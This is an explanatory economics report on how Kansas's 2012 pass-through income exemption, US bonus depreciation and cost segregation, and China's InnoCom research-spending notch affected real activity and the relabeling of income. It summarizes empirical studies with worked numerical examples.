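In May 2012 Kansas passed a law ending its income tax on the profits of pass-through businesses, starting in January 2013. The exemption covered sole proprietors, partnerships, S corporations and farms, as well as rent and royalties. Wages stayed taxable, but the same law lowered the rates, replacing brackets of 3.5, 6.25 and 6.45 percent with brackets of 3.0 and 4.9 percent. The tax on C corporations did not change.

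Governor Sam Brownback said the reform would be "like a shot of adrenaline into the heart of the Kansas economy". *The Kansas Tax Experiment* (McCloskey 2018) reports that Brownback's office projected 22,900 new jobs, and that the legislature dropped some of the measures he had proposed to help pay for the cuts. After years of budget shortfalls, the legislature overrode his veto in June 2017 and repealed the exemption retroactively to the start of that year, so it lasted four tax years, 2013 to 2016.

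Before 2013, Kansas taxed an extra dollar of wages and an extra dollar of business profit equally. Afterward, it taxed the wages at up to 4.9 percent and did not tax the profit. Residents could benefit by starting or expanding a business, or by relabeling their wages as profit.

### The same job on two tax forms

*The Impact of State Taxes on Pass-Through Businesses* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a custodian who arranges for her employer to pay her as an independent contractor. Suppose a hospital pays her $40,000 a year, and her husband's salary already puts the couple in the top Kansas bracket. The hospital owes $3,060 in payroll tax on her wages, so employing her costs $43,060. If she becomes a contractor, the hospital can pay her $43,060 as a fee, and she owes both halves of the payroll tax.

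| | Employee | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the hospital | $43,060 | $43,060 |
| Federal payroll taxes, both halves | $6,120 | $6,084 |
| Income counted for federal income tax | $40,000 | $40,018 |
| Kansas income tax at 4.9 percent | $1,960 | $0 |

When a hospital cleaner switches from employee to contractor, her federal taxes hardly change, but she no longer pays Kansas income tax on her earnings. She cleans the same floors, but the hospital now reports her pay on Form 1099-MISC, for contractors, instead of Form W-2, for employees. She also has to file Schedule C, the part of the federal return for sole proprietors, so she looks like a new small business in tax statistics.

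The new label may be false. Under federal rules, a worker is generally an employee if the hospital still controls her hours and methods, regardless of the contract. If she sets her own hours and takes on other clients, the label is easier to defend, but her job has also changed a little.

Business owners could relabel their pay more easily. The owner of an S corporation who also worked in it could take less income as salary and more as profit, as long as the salary stayed reasonable under federal law. A highly paid employee could form a company and do the same. DeBacker and colleagues cite a press report that the University of Kansas basketball coach, who worked through his own company, paid state income tax on only $230,000 of its $3 million in annual profits.

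### Tests for relabeling

To find out how common this was, DeBacker and colleagues used federal tax records for 2010 to 2014. The reform changed what Kansans owed the state but not federal reporting rules, so the definitions of income are the same throughout. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare Kansas residents with residents of Colorado, Missouri, Nebraska and Oklahoma. Their main sample, which excludes people who moved between states, is a random tenth of filers aged 18 to 60, nearly 1.9 million returns. The figures below come from the 2016 draft.

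After the reform, Kansans became 0.5 percentage points more likely to report income as sole proprietors, compared with about 18 percent of filers who did so in the whole sample. The researchers looked for signs that these were working businesses and found essentially no increase in proprietors with more than $5,000 of expenses. This only suggests relabeling, because a real consultant or piano teacher may also spend very little. In a more direct test, they counted people who received a W-2 from a firm one year and a 1099-MISC from the same firm the next, as an employee relabeled as a contractor would. By 2014 this had become 0.2 percentage points more common in Kansas, on the order of a thousand people.

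They then examined everyone who had been a sole proprietor in both 2010 and 2011. The Kansans among them reported $357 more business income in 2013, and $438 more in 2014, than the comparison with neighboring states would predict. For a typical proprietor, the exemption raised the net-of-tax rate from about 0.80 to 0.85, or by 6.7 percent. In the draft, they estimate that the elasticity of business income was 0.9 in the first year and 1.1 in the second. Both are high compared with the range of 0.12 to 0.4 that Saez and colleagues gave for taxable income.

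The entire increase in reported business income came from people who had also earned wages before the reform. Proprietors with no wages reported slightly less business income than expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. This pattern fits relabeling, since only the first group had wages to relabel. It also counts against the explanation that proprietors hid less income once Kansas stopped taxing it, because those without wages would then have reported more too. The two groups probably differ in other ways, as the authors acknowledge.

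The size of the elasticity is less certain than its source. Kansas proprietors were already reporting $164 more than expected in 2012, before the exemption began. Some may have reorganized early, since the law passed in May, but if the gap had another cause, the later estimates include that effect too. Measured from 2012, the increases are $193 and $275, and the elasticities fall to about 0.5 and 0.7. An earlier draft by DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, with data only to 2013, estimated an elasticity of roughly 0.4.

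The evidence is weaker for partnerships, S corporations and landlords, who report on a different form, Schedule E. Their income in Kansas was $772 above expectation in 2013 and $652 above it in 2014, but it was furthest above expectation in 2012, by $1,106. Owners had half a year's notice that profit would soon be tax-free, so a timing shift should have lowered their 2012 income. Something other than the exemption probably raised it. The estimates for owners without wages, $467 and $499, have margins of error too wide to distinguish them from zero or from the estimates for owners with wages, though the authors interpret them as showing no response.

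### Tests for real activity

Sole proprietors list their expenses on their federal returns, which gives some indication of whether they invested or hired. DeBacker and colleagues used depreciation, the yearly deduction for equipment, as a proxy for investment. Depreciation did not change significantly in 2013 and fell slightly in 2014. Wages paid to employees rose by $121 per established proprietor in 2014, which DeBacker and colleagues call their best evidence of a real response. Only about 15 percent of US sole proprietors have any employees. If the same was true in Kansas and only those proprietors paid more, the increase was about $800 each, enough for a few weeks of part-time help.

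Partnerships and S corporations are more likely than sole proprietors to have employees, so a real response might show up there instead. *Pass-Through Entity Responses to Preferential Tax Rates* (DeBacker, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) used these firms' federal returns to compare Kansas with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen to match Kansas's path before the reform. It found no effect on gross receipts, capital investment or employment.

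They did find that partners changed how they took their pay. A partner who works in the business can receive a guaranteed payment, which is fixed in advance regardless of profit, or take a larger share of the profit. When Kansas repealed the preferential rate on guaranteed payments, partnerships reduced them. This is some of the clearest evidence in the Kansas studies that owners were responding to the tax rule and not just following an old bookkeeping habit. The change was not purely relabeling, though, because a partner who gives up a fixed payment bears more risk if the business does badly. S corporations made no such change, perhaps because the reasonable-salary rule left them less room to do so.

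### Mostly relabeling, but not much of it

In the 2016 draft, DeBacker and colleagues described the responses they found as "overwhelmingly tax avoidance". This describes the mix of responses and does not mean that Kansans relabeled a great deal of income. They estimated that wages recharacterized as business income cost the state about $8.6 million, or 1.7 percent of the roughly $496 million fall in revenue between 2012 and 2013.

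At a tax rate of 4.9 percent, $8.6 million in tax corresponds to about $175 million of wages. Kansas lost far more on people who changed nothing, such as a plumber who had always been a sole proprietor and stopped owing tax on his profit. The $496 million fall also includes the cost of the lower rates on wages. But even if the exemption caused only half of the fall, relabeled wages would account for about 3.5 percent of that half.

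Many people at the time thought the relabeling was much larger. The state had estimated that about 191,000 business owners would benefit, and *The Wichita Eagle* later reported that almost 334,000 taxpayers had claimed the exemption in its first year. Some supporters of the tax cuts used the apparent surge to explain why the cuts had not produced growth. *Kansas Provides Compelling Evidence of Failure of "Supply-Side" Tax Cuts* (2017), by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank critical of the cuts, showed that the state's estimate was too low because it counted only sole proprietors on 2009 returns. It left out more than 50,000 farms and 78,000 owners of other pass-through businesses. According to federal data, the number of Kansans with any pass-through income rose by only 2 percent from 2012 to 2015.

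CBPP had an interest in showing that avoidance was modest, since widespread avoidance would have given the tax cuts' defenders an excuse. Its correction of the count is sound, but the count can't measure how much avoidance occurred. For example, it doesn't change when an S corporation owner halves his salary and takes the rest as profit, because he was already included.

Few companies changed their legal form, unlike after the 1986 reform. An average of 347 C corporations a year switched to S status from 2010 to 2012. The number rose to 575 in 2013 and fell back to 369 in 2014, out of more than 27,000 C corporations in the state.

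Relabeling was probably not more common because it would have cost people more than 4.9 cents on the dollar. An employee who becomes a contractor may lose health insurance and unemployment coverage, and her employer risks penalties for misclassifying her. Responses to a later federal tax cut were similar. From 2018 the United States let most owners deduct 20 percent of their pass-through income. Goodman, Lim and colleagues (2021) found in *How Do Business Owners Respond to a Tax Cut?* that partnerships cut non-qualifying forms of owner pay by about 10 percent. S corporations cut owners' wages by at most 3 percent, and there was no evidence that employees became contractors. They summarize the Kansas studies as finding generally small effects on both real activity and income shifting, apart from the change in guaranteed payments.

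### Statewide data and slower effects

Studies of the whole Kansas economy consistently find that the reform did not produce the promised growth, but they provide little evidence on relabeling. McCloskey built a synthetic Kansas from other states and found that from 2013 to 2015 the real state had on average about 5,200 more proprietors and 38,300 fewer wage and salary jobs. Employees becoming contractors could explain only a small part of the job shortfall, which is about seven times the gap in proprietors. Neither gap is statistically significant at the usual levels, and in some of her comparisons the real and synthetic states had begun to diverge before 2013. She also notes that an aircraft manufacturer with more than 2,000 employees in Kansas left the state around that time, probably for reasons unrelated to the tax.

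*Effects of Kansas' Tax Reform of 2012* (Hayes 2017) used the same method and found no increase in output per person or weekly working hours. In fiscal years 2014 and 2015, income tax revenue was almost 50 percent below that of the synthetic Kansas.

*Pass-Through Taxation and Economic Outcomes*, a 2026 preprint, extends the comparison to 2017 and finds the same large loss of revenue without gains in output, personal income or employment. Proprietors' income rose relative to the synthetic control, and the author infers that taxpayers reclassified income. The evidence is too weak to support that inference, because the method gave increases of similar size for states that had no reform. The results are consistent with the $175 million of relabeling that DeBacker and colleagues estimated, but statewide data could easily miss an amount that small next to the billions that Kansas proprietors earn.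 The matched W-2 and 1099-MISC forms that DeBacker and colleagues used remain better evidence of relabeling.

The exemption had at least one real effect. Acquah-Sarpong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tax Cuts Ease Liquidity Constraints?*, studied firms in the Kansas City area, which straddles the border with Missouri. Firms on the Kansas side cut their average delay in paying debts by a third. The improvement was temporary and significant only among small and unlisted establishments. Extra cash evidently helped some of them pay suppliers on time, even if they didn't expand.

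In the published version of the main study, *The impact of state taxes on pass-through businesses* (2019), DeBacker, Heim and colleagues qualify the relabeling account. They conclude that the exemption led people to recharacterize income and also to shift effort from wage work to work paid as business income. A teacher who stops teaching a summer course for wages and tutors privately instead has changed what she does, even if she works the same hours. This report counts that as a real response, though it adds little or nothing to total output. They still found little evidence that real economic activity increased.

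The main study also covers only two years of the exemption. A firm may need longer than that to find a site, borrow money and put up a building, so the study can't rule out a slower response in investment. Cuts in public spending may have offset some of the growth that the tax cuts caused. The state's general fund spending per resident fell by 5.5 percent after inflation between fiscal years 2012 and 2016.

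Owners may also have doubted that the exemption would last. DeBacker and colleagues point out that anyone who thought the state could not afford it had reason to expect higher taxes later, and so less reason to invest. Such doubts discourage relabeling less, because a partner who takes more of her pay as profit saves tax in the same year and can switch back if the rule changes. Owners might therefore have invested more if they had expected the exemption to be permanent.

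## Faster tax write-offs for equipment in the United States

Kansas gave its tax break to a type of income, so a taxpayer could qualify by describing her pay differently. Since 2001 the US federal government has offered a tax break to firms that buy equipment, so a firm ordinarily has to buy something to get it. Economists found a much larger real response to this policy than in Kansas, along with some timing shifts and, for buildings, relabeling.

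### How a faster write-off lowers the price

A business deducts wages and advertising from its taxable income in the year it pays for them, but must spread the cost of a machine over several years, on a schedule set by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Bonus depreciation lets the business deduct an extra share of the cost in the year of purchase and the rest on the usual schedule. The total deduction stays the same, but the business gets the tax savings sooner.

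Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) give the example of a $1,000 computer in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*. The buyer pays tax at 35 percent and normally deducts $200 a year for five years, starting in the year of purchase, which saves $70 of tax each year. With 50 percent bonus depreciation, the buyer deducts $500 at once plus a fifth of the remaining $500 each year, which saves $210 in the first year and $35 in each of the next four, for the same total of $350.

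Money that arrives later is worth less, because the firm could have invested it or borrowed less in the meantime. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the normal savings are worth $307.10 on the day of purchase and the savings with the bonus are worth $328.55, so the bonus works like a price cut of $21.45.

The gain is larger for assets with longer schedules. Let *z* be the present value of the deductions on one dollar of equipment under the normal schedule, *b* the bonus share and *τ* the tax rate. The bonus lets the firm deduct the share *b* immediately, which raises the present value of those deductions from *z* to 1 per dollar. The gain per dollar spent is therefore *τ* × *b* × (1 − *z*), and a longer schedule means a lower *z*. The table extends the example to longer schedules, again with equal yearly deductions.

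| Normal write-off period | Value of tax savings per $1,000, normal schedule | With 50 percent bonus | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $307 | $329 | $21 |
| 10 years | $263 | $307 | $43 |
| 20 years | $198 | $274 | $76 |

Actual US schedules put more of the deductions in the early years, which makes the gains a little smaller. The schedule depends on a machine's legal category, not how long it lasts. Curtis and colleagues note that firms deduct equipment for cutting timber over five years and equipment for making pulp and paper over seven. Two plants may therefore gain different amounts from the same bonus on very similar machines, and researchers have used these differences to measure the bonus's effect.

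### Investment in the two bonus periods

Congress allowed 30 percent bonus depreciation from 2001, raised it to 50 percent in 2003 and let it expire at the end of 2004. It brought back the 50 percent bonus in 2008 and raised it to 100 percent from September 2010 to the end of 2011. Both times it was trying to stimulate a weak economy, so a simple comparison of investment before and after would mix the effects of the bonus and the recession.

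Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, compared industries within the same year, applying difference-in-differences to the tax returns of more than 120,000 corporations from 1993 to 2010. Telecommunications companies, food manufacturers and car dealers buy a lot of equipment with long write-off schedules, while building contractors, computer makers and professional firms buy mostly equipment with short ones. All of them could use the bonus, but it was worth more to the industries with long schedules. Investment in the two groups followed similar paths before each bonus period and diverged when the bonus applied.

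Zwick and Mahon found that when the present value of deductions rose by one cent per dollar of equipment, a firm's investment rose by about 3.7 percent. Bonus depreciation raised that value by an average of 4.8 cents in 2001 to 2004 and 7.8 cents in 2008 to 2010, which implies increases of roughly 18 and 29 percent for the average firm. But large firms responded less and do most of the investing. After weighting firms by their investment and extending the estimates to businesses outside the sample, Zwick and Mahon concluded that the bonus raised eligible investment by 10.4 percent in the first period and 16.9 percent in the second.

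These totals are less certain than the differences between industries, because every firm was eligible and there is no economy without the bonus to compare with. If the industries that gained least did not respond at all, the increases would be 3.9 and 6.0 percent. Zwick and Mahon treat these as lower bounds, but the true figures could be lower if the extra investment raised prices for everyone else. They cite House and Shapiro's finding that equipment prices did not rise in the first period.

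The response depended on a firm's size and finances. Firms in the bottom three tenths by sales responded about twice as strongly as those in the top three tenths, and firms with little cash responded more than twice as strongly as firms with plenty. The whole effect came from firms with taxable income. The estimated response of firms making a loss was close to zero, even though they can carry their deductions forward to a profitable year and so still get some value from the bonus.

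This pattern helps explain how a price cut of around 2 percent on a computer could matter so much. In the example, the present value rises by only $21, but the first-year tax bill falls by an extra $140, and a firm that has trouble borrowing may care more about the $140. If it discounts the future at 20 percent a year instead of 7, its gain in present value rises from $21 to $49. Another possible explanation from Zwick and Mahon is that firms replace equipment in large steps because doing so is disruptive, so a small saving can persuade those that were nearly ready. Their data fit both explanations.

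### Whether the firms really bought more

These estimates come from tax returns, so firms might have reported more equipment without buying more. Zwick and Mahon checked for this in several ways. The most useful was to examine reported spending on buildings, most of which did not qualify for the bonus. If firms had relabeled building costs as equipment, this spending should have fallen as reported equipment spending rose. It did not fall measurably, although the margin of error allows for a modest drop.

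The researchers also found a similar response in the capital spending that public companies report to their shareholders, a figure that does not directly affect their tax. Firms that gained more from the bonus increased their payrolls, borrowed more and became less likely to pay dividends, as one would expect if they were financing real purchases. Their rental payments grew slightly, so they were not just buying machines they would otherwise have leased. Tax preparers told the researchers that inventing equipment purchases is a poor way to avoid tax, since an auditor can ask for the receipts and the purchase stays on the return for years.

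A shift in timing, such as buying a truck in 2004 that was planned for 2006, is harder to rule out. Zwick and Mahon tested whether a more generous bonus lowered investment two years later. They found a small, statistically insignificant decline and concluded that there was little shifting. But the margin of error is wide enough that about half of the initial response could have reversed.

Curtis and colleagues provide better evidence on this because they followed the same manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011 and could measure each plant's accumulated equipment and buildings. They used the Census Bureau's confidential surveys, which do not affect a plant's tax bill, and compared the third of plants that gained most from the bonus with the rest. After 2001, the first group invested 15.8 percent more per year relative to the others. Its capital was also 7.8 percent higher over the decade,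 whereas it would eventually have returned to the comparison group's level if the plants had only brought purchases forward.

By 2011, employment at the same plants had also risen 9.5 percent relative to the comparison plants, with the largest increase, 11.5 percent, among production workers. Output grew too, but productivity did not. Curtis and colleagues estimate that about 90 percent of the effect on production jobs came from plants expanding because their costs had fallen. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent, which they attribute entirely to a change in who was hired, including more young workers and workers with less education.

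US manufacturing employment fell steeply in these years, so some of the relative gain in jobs probably came from plants cutting fewer jobs. The main sample includes only plants that operated throughout the period, but the researchers found similar job gains in industry data that cover plants that opened or closed. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019), an earlier study, found that employment and total earnings rose more in counties whose industries benefited more from the bonus. The firms that responded made real changes that lasted for years, but neither study shows how many jobs the policy added nationally, since the favored plants and counties may have taken customers or workers from others.

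Relabeling is therefore not firms' default response to a tax rule. The equipment rule rewarded purchases, and for most firms the cheapest way to qualify was to buy equipment. Slemrod's hierarchy, which ranks investment among the least responsive choices, describes what firms usually do, but the order depends on which responses a rule makes cheap.

The purchases are also weak evidence of whether a firm is determined to pay less tax. A firm that spends $1,000 to gain $21 in present value must want the machine for other reasons, so the result mostly shows that firms buy more equipment when it costs less. How firms treat other deductions is better evidence of tax planning. Among taxable firms, those with small unused losses from earlier years responded almost three times as strongly to the bonus as those with large ones, which could use the old losses to cut their tax instead.

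### Purchases at the end of the year

Firms shift purchases within the year. Xu and Zwick (2024), in *Tax Policy and Abnormal Investment Behavior*, found that capital spending by US public companies from 1984 to 2016 was on average 36 percent higher in the last quarter of the financial year than in the first three.

Tax rules give firms a reason to buy equipment just before the year ends. The rules treat most equipment as if the firm bought it in the middle of the year, so a firm can claim half a year's depreciation on a computer that arrives on December 31. If the firm waits until January 1, the same schedule starts a year later. Xu and Zwick calculate that buying $100 of computers one day earlier is worth $2.04 in present value. A firm also knows its profit better in December than in March, so it can wait to see whether it has income to offset.

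Several findings suggest that tax explains part of the year-end spike in spending. The spike appears in companies whose financial year ends in months other than December, and when 81 companies moved the end of their year by six months, the spike moved too. The median company with taxable income spent about 20 percent more in the last quarter than in the earlier ones, while companies without taxable income had no clear spike. Spikes were smaller than average in Australia, New Zealand and France, where a firm that buys equipment in the last month can deduct only one month of depreciation for that year.

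Year-end spikes in equipment spending also happen because managers sometimes use up their budgets so that head office won't cut next year's. Xu and Zwick found larger spikes in companies with more complicated internal structures, where this is probably more common. But budget habits don't explain why the same company has larger spikes in years when it has taxable income.

Manufacturers' shipments of equipment jumped in the months when many companies end their financial year, and suppliers built up stocks beforehand. This means companies didn't only change invoice dates, but it doesn't show whether they would have bought the same equipment a few weeks later.

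The executives Goolsbee studied, who exercised options in 1992 to avoid the higher tax of 1993, mostly changed the timing of their income. Companies' year-end equipment purchases seem to be different. Xu and Zwick followed companies for three years after a large spike in investment and found that investment did not drop back. It rose more at companies that had taxable income in the year of the spike than at those that did not, by about 40 percent on average. To make the two groups comparable, the researchers included only companies within $10 million of zero taxable income.

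That range is still wide, and a company that has just become profitable may invest more later for reasons unrelated to tax. The researchers controlled for earnings and cash, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They think companies often bring forward purchases from several years ahead, which would spread the reversal thinly over a long period and make it hard to detect. Buying a machine five years early is a timing shift, but it gives the company five years' use of a machine it would not otherwise have had.

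Smaller firms face a sharper incentive under Section 179, a separate provision that lets them deduct the full cost of equipment at once, up to a limit. Zwick and Mahon found 5 to 15 times as many firms within $250 of the limit as the surrounding pattern would predict, and when Congress raised the limit, the cluster moved with it. Loss-making firms did not cluster there. As with other bunching, the cluster doesn't show whether the firms in it bought more equipment, delayed purchases until January or chose which receipts to report.

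### Buildings reclassified as equipment

Relabeling is easier when a firm already owns the asset or would have bought it anyway. US firms generally deduct the cost of a commercial building over 39 years, but the tax code treats some parts of the building, such as carpet, as equipment. An owner can hire an engineer or accountant to divide the price between the two, a practice called cost segregation. According to the Journal of Accountancy, this reclassifies real property as personal property, which has a shorter schedule and can qualify for bonus depreciation.

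The Texas Real Estate Research Center gives the example of a $2 million building bought on January 1, 2004. Without cost segregation, the owner deducts $51,282 in the first year. If a cost segregation study finds that 15 percent of the building counts as personal property with a seven-year schedule, the owner can deduct $100,000 of that $300,000 under Section 179 and half of the remaining $200,000 as bonus depreciation. With the regular first-year deductions on the rest, the first-year total is about $258,000. The building is the same, and the owner still deducts $2 million over time.

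The Tax Adviser calls the technique legitimate, and it may produce a more accurate return, since carpet wears out faster than walls. In other cases, an owner might stretch the category to include parts of the structure. The IRS issued a 115-page guide in 2004 to help its agents examine these studies, according to *Buying or building real estate?* by the accounting firm Wipfli.

Reclassifying can also raise the owner's taxes when they sell the building. According to the Journal of Accountancy article, which assumes a 35 percent income tax rate, the tax rate on the part of the gain that reflects past depreciation may be up to 10 percentage points higher for reclassified items than for the building. An owner who plans to sell soon therefore has less reason to reclassify.

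More generous bonus depreciation makes relabeling more valuable. O'Connor's *IRS Views and Rules on Cost Segregation*, from a company that sells cost segregation studies, gives the example of an office building. A study adds $135,884 to the building's first-year depreciation under ordinary rules and $1,187,055 under the 2017 tax act, while the fee after tax is $3,150 in both cases. Even if this sales material greatly overstates the savings, many owners would find a study worth buying.

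Accountants have described how the practice works, but not how much building cost owners move into equipment nationally. It could account for some of the response Zwick and Mahon measured, particularly since real estate companies are in the group that gained most from the bonus. But they found that spending on buildings didn't fall, which suggests that relabeling was a small part of the response. Relabeling also can't explain why Curtis and colleagues found more workers in manufacturing plants.

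### Full write-offs since 2017 and the 2025 act

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 raised the bonus to 100 percent, which economists call full expensing, and extended it to used equipment. The act also cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which made each deduction worth less. Under the act's original terms, the bonus fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and would have reached zero in 2027.

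In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which permanently restored the 100 percent bonus for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year. At a 21 percent tax rate, raising the bonus from 40 to 100 percent is worth about $15 per $1,000 of spending on the five-year computer in the earlier example, and about $55 on an asset with a 20-year schedule. These gains are somewhat smaller than those from the 50 percent bonus when the tax rate was 35 percent, so the earlier estimates suggest a positive but smaller response.

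Because the bonus is now permanent, firms no longer need to hurry to buy before it expires, as they did in 2004. They still gain by buying on December 31 instead of January 1, and at a 7 percent discount rate this gain is about $1.40 per $100 of equipment. Firms that had already ordered equipment in the spring of 2025, before the act passed, also received the larger deduction, which costs the government revenue without changing what those firms did.

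Studies as detailed as those of the earlier bonus periods will take years, because researchers receive the necessary tax returns and surveys after a long delay. Early investment figures for 2025 and 2026 are hard to interpret because they include the rush to import ahead of the 2025 tariffs.

The 2025 act also lets firms deduct the full cost of certain new buildings used in manufacturing, so researchers can no longer rely on buildings as a clean comparison for equipment. Firms now have an incentive to classify more rooms in those buildings as production space. *The Engineering of Tax Savings*, by Rehmann, an accounting firm that offers cost segregation studies, explains that offices, sales areas and storage for finished goods don't qualify, but that the whole building does if production takes up at least 95 percent of it.

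This creates a notch. The owner of a factory with 94 percent production space can immediately deduct the cost of only that part, but at 95 percent she can deduct the cost of the whole building. She could reach 95 percent by replacing some desks with a machine, which would be a real response, or by relabeling a storeroom as part of the production line. China attached a tax cut to a similar threshold for research spending, and firms reached it partly by relabeling other spending as research.

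## China's tax cut for firms above a research spending threshold

China taxes most company profits at 25 percent, but a company that qualifies as a high-tech enterprise under the InnoCom program pays 15 percent. To qualify, it has to spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development, and the lower rate applies to its entire profit. The minimum is therefore a notch, like the 95 percent rule for American factories. A company that falls just short has a strong reason to do a little more research or to relabel other expenses as research.

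Before 2008, Chinese-owned companies paid tax at 33 percent and foreign-owned ones at between 15 and 24 percent, and the program set a single minimum for research spending of 5 percent of sales. In 2008 the government introduced a common tax rate of 25 percent and made the research minimum depend on company size. The minimum became 6 percent for companies with annual sales below 50 million yuan (about $7.75 million), 4 percent for those with sales up to 200 million yuan, and 3 percent for larger ones. A company must also earn 60 percent of its sales from high-tech products and employ enough graduates and research staff. It must apply, undergo an audit and show that it met the requirements over the previous three years.

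Suppose a company sells goods worth 1,000 million yuan a year and makes a profit of 70 million, which is about the average margin in Chinese tax records. The lower rate saves it 7 million a year, and it needs 30 million of research to get it. If it already spends 29 million, one more million earns it seven. If it spends 23 million, the saving just covers the missing 7 million, even if the extra research is useless. If it spends 15 million, it would have to double its research to save 7 million. That makes sense only if the research is valuable in itself or if the company can count some of its existing spending as research. (The example ignores the tax deduction for the research, which makes it somewhat cheaper.)

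### Firms at the thresholds

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Only 8 percent of the records show any research spending. Among firms that reported research spending in 2011, large clusters reported exactly 3, 4 or 6 percent of sales. When the researchers separated the firms by size, each group clustered only at its own threshold.

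The clusters also changed with the rules. In survey data from before the reform, firms clustered only at 5 percent. Large foreign-owned firms did not cluster in those years, when most of them already paid low tax rates. After 2008 they lost those rates, and a clear cluster appeared at 3 percent.

Chen and colleagues measured the response by comparing each cluster with a smooth curve fitted to firms too far from the threshold for the program to affect them. Within the affected range, firms reported more research than the curve predicts, by 25 percent for large firms in 2011, 17 percent for medium ones and 10 percent for small ones. When they applied the same method to large foreign firms before 2008, at a threshold that did not yet exist, they found a small negative effect, which suggests the curve does not create a response by itself.

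The percentages are averages that include firms that did nothing. In 2011, about half of the large firms and about 80 percent of the small firms that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the program's other requirements and to the difficulty of expanding research quickly. The firms that did move must have raised their reported research by much more than the average. The 2011 estimate for medium firms is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, but the 2009 estimate is almost the same and much more precise.

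### Administrative expenses recorded as research

Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, along with office salaries, business travel and office equipment. Tax officials and company executives told Chen and colleagues that the most likely form of manipulation was moving expenses between these categories, which auditors may find hard to spot.

Suppose the company with sales of 1,000 million yuan records 22 million of research and 50 million of other administrative expenses. If it hires engineers to reach the threshold, it will record 30 million of research and 50 million of other administrative expenses. If it instead relabels 8 million of office costs as research, it will record 30 million and 42 million. Recorded research is the same in both cases, so the researchers looked at other administrative expenses.

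They found that other administrative expenses, as a share of sales, dropped abruptly at each threshold.

| Firm size (annual sales) | Research needed, share of sales | Rise in reported research, 2009 | Rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 million yuan) | 6% | 5% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| Medium (50 to 200 million yuan) | 4% | 17% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
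| Large (over 200 million yuan) | 3% | 16% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

For large firms, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. It occurs only at the threshold for a firm's own size group, so it is hard to explain as a change that all firms go through as they spend more on research.

The threshold is set as a share of sales, so firms could also have reached it by underreporting their sales or by billing customers later, which would be a timing shift. A company with sales just below 200 million yuan could have overstated them to qualify for the 3 percent threshold. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms manipulated sales in either direction. The tax authority holds copies of invoices between firms for the value-added tax, which makes it risky to report false sales or invent purchases. Managers may also dislike underreporting sales because their superiors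 judge them by sales. Selling expenses, which firms record separately, did not drop by a statistically significant amount at the thresholds.

The drop in administrative expenses is an inexact measure of relabeling, because firms choose whether to take part, and a company with a small head office might be more likely to qualify for other reasons. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in their *Online Appendix for “Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China”* (2021) by comparing the average for all large firms in the affected range with a prediction based on firms outside it. They estimated that the program reduced other administrative expenses by 0.33 percent of sales. This is smaller than the drop at the threshold, as expected, because the average includes many firms that didn't respond.

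Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the drop in administrative spending may not be relabeling in their sense. A firm might really cut its office spending to pay for research. Or the tax break might lead it to keep better accounts and find research spending it had previously recorded under general administration.

A company that lets two clerks go and hires an engineer has made a real response. If it instead reclassifies an "administrator" who was already testing new alloys, it has corrected a label without doing any additional research. The new entry is accurate, which matters to an auditor, but the government has still paid for research the company was already doing.

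### Choosing between research and relabeling

To estimate how much of the reported research was real, Chen and colleagues modeled a firm's decision. The firm works out how much research it would do if it ignored the program, then compares its profit in that case with its profit if it reports exactly the minimum and pays the lower tax rate. If it chooses the minimum, it also decides how much of the reported amount will be real.

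Real research costs money and raises the firm's productivity in the next period. It also has an adjustment cost, which rises with research's share of sales and is higher for firms with few promising projects. Relabeling avoids these costs but risks detection and punishment. Certification also has a cost, which varies between firms and helps explain why some stay just below the threshold.

For a firm that reports the minimum, the best amount of real research satisfies

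(1 − *t*)(1 + *b* × *d*) = *h* + *g*.

Here *d* is real research as a share of sales, *b* is the firm's adjustment cost and *t* is its current tax rate, so the left side is the after-tax cost of another yuan of real research. On the right, *g* is the after-tax profit that yuan brings through higher productivity, and *h* is the expected penalty the firm avoids by relabeling one yuan less. A firm with a high *b* pays more for real research and relabels more.

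The equation also explains why a firm that relabels usually does some extra research. The lower tax rate lets it keep more of the gain from higher productivity, and each additional yuan of real research makes the rest of its claim less risky.

Chen and colleagues assume that *h* rises with the share of reported research that is relabeled, *δ*, according to *h* = *e*^(*ηδ*), and they estimate *η* at about 6.8. On this estimate, the cost of relabeling another yuan roughly doubles with every ten percentage points added to the relabeled share, so relabeling is cheap in small amounts but very expensive in large ones. They inferred this from what firms did because they had no data on the penalties firms expected. If some bookkeepers refused to relabel more, their refusal would appear in the estimate as a high penalty.

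The researchers simulated 30,000 firms and adjusted the model until the simulated firms resembled the large firms in the tax records, which do over 80 percent of the research. The main estimates depend on different features of the data.

| What the model estimates | Main evidence in the tax records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of relabeling | Drop in other administrative expenses at 3 percent | Firms relabel 24.2 percent of reported research on average |
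| Effect of research on productivity | Difference in productivity between firms above and below the threshold | Doubling real research raises productivity by 9 percent |
| Adjustment cost | Spread of research spending away from the threshold | Participants' costs are 24.3 percent lower than those of firms in the affected range that stay out |
| Certification cost | Number of firms just below the threshold and research spending just above it | 4.4 percent of participants' expected profit |

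The extent of relabeling, estimated at 24.2 percent, varies a lot between firms. A tenth of participants relabeled less than about 4 percent of their reported research, and a tenth relabeled more than about 42 percent.

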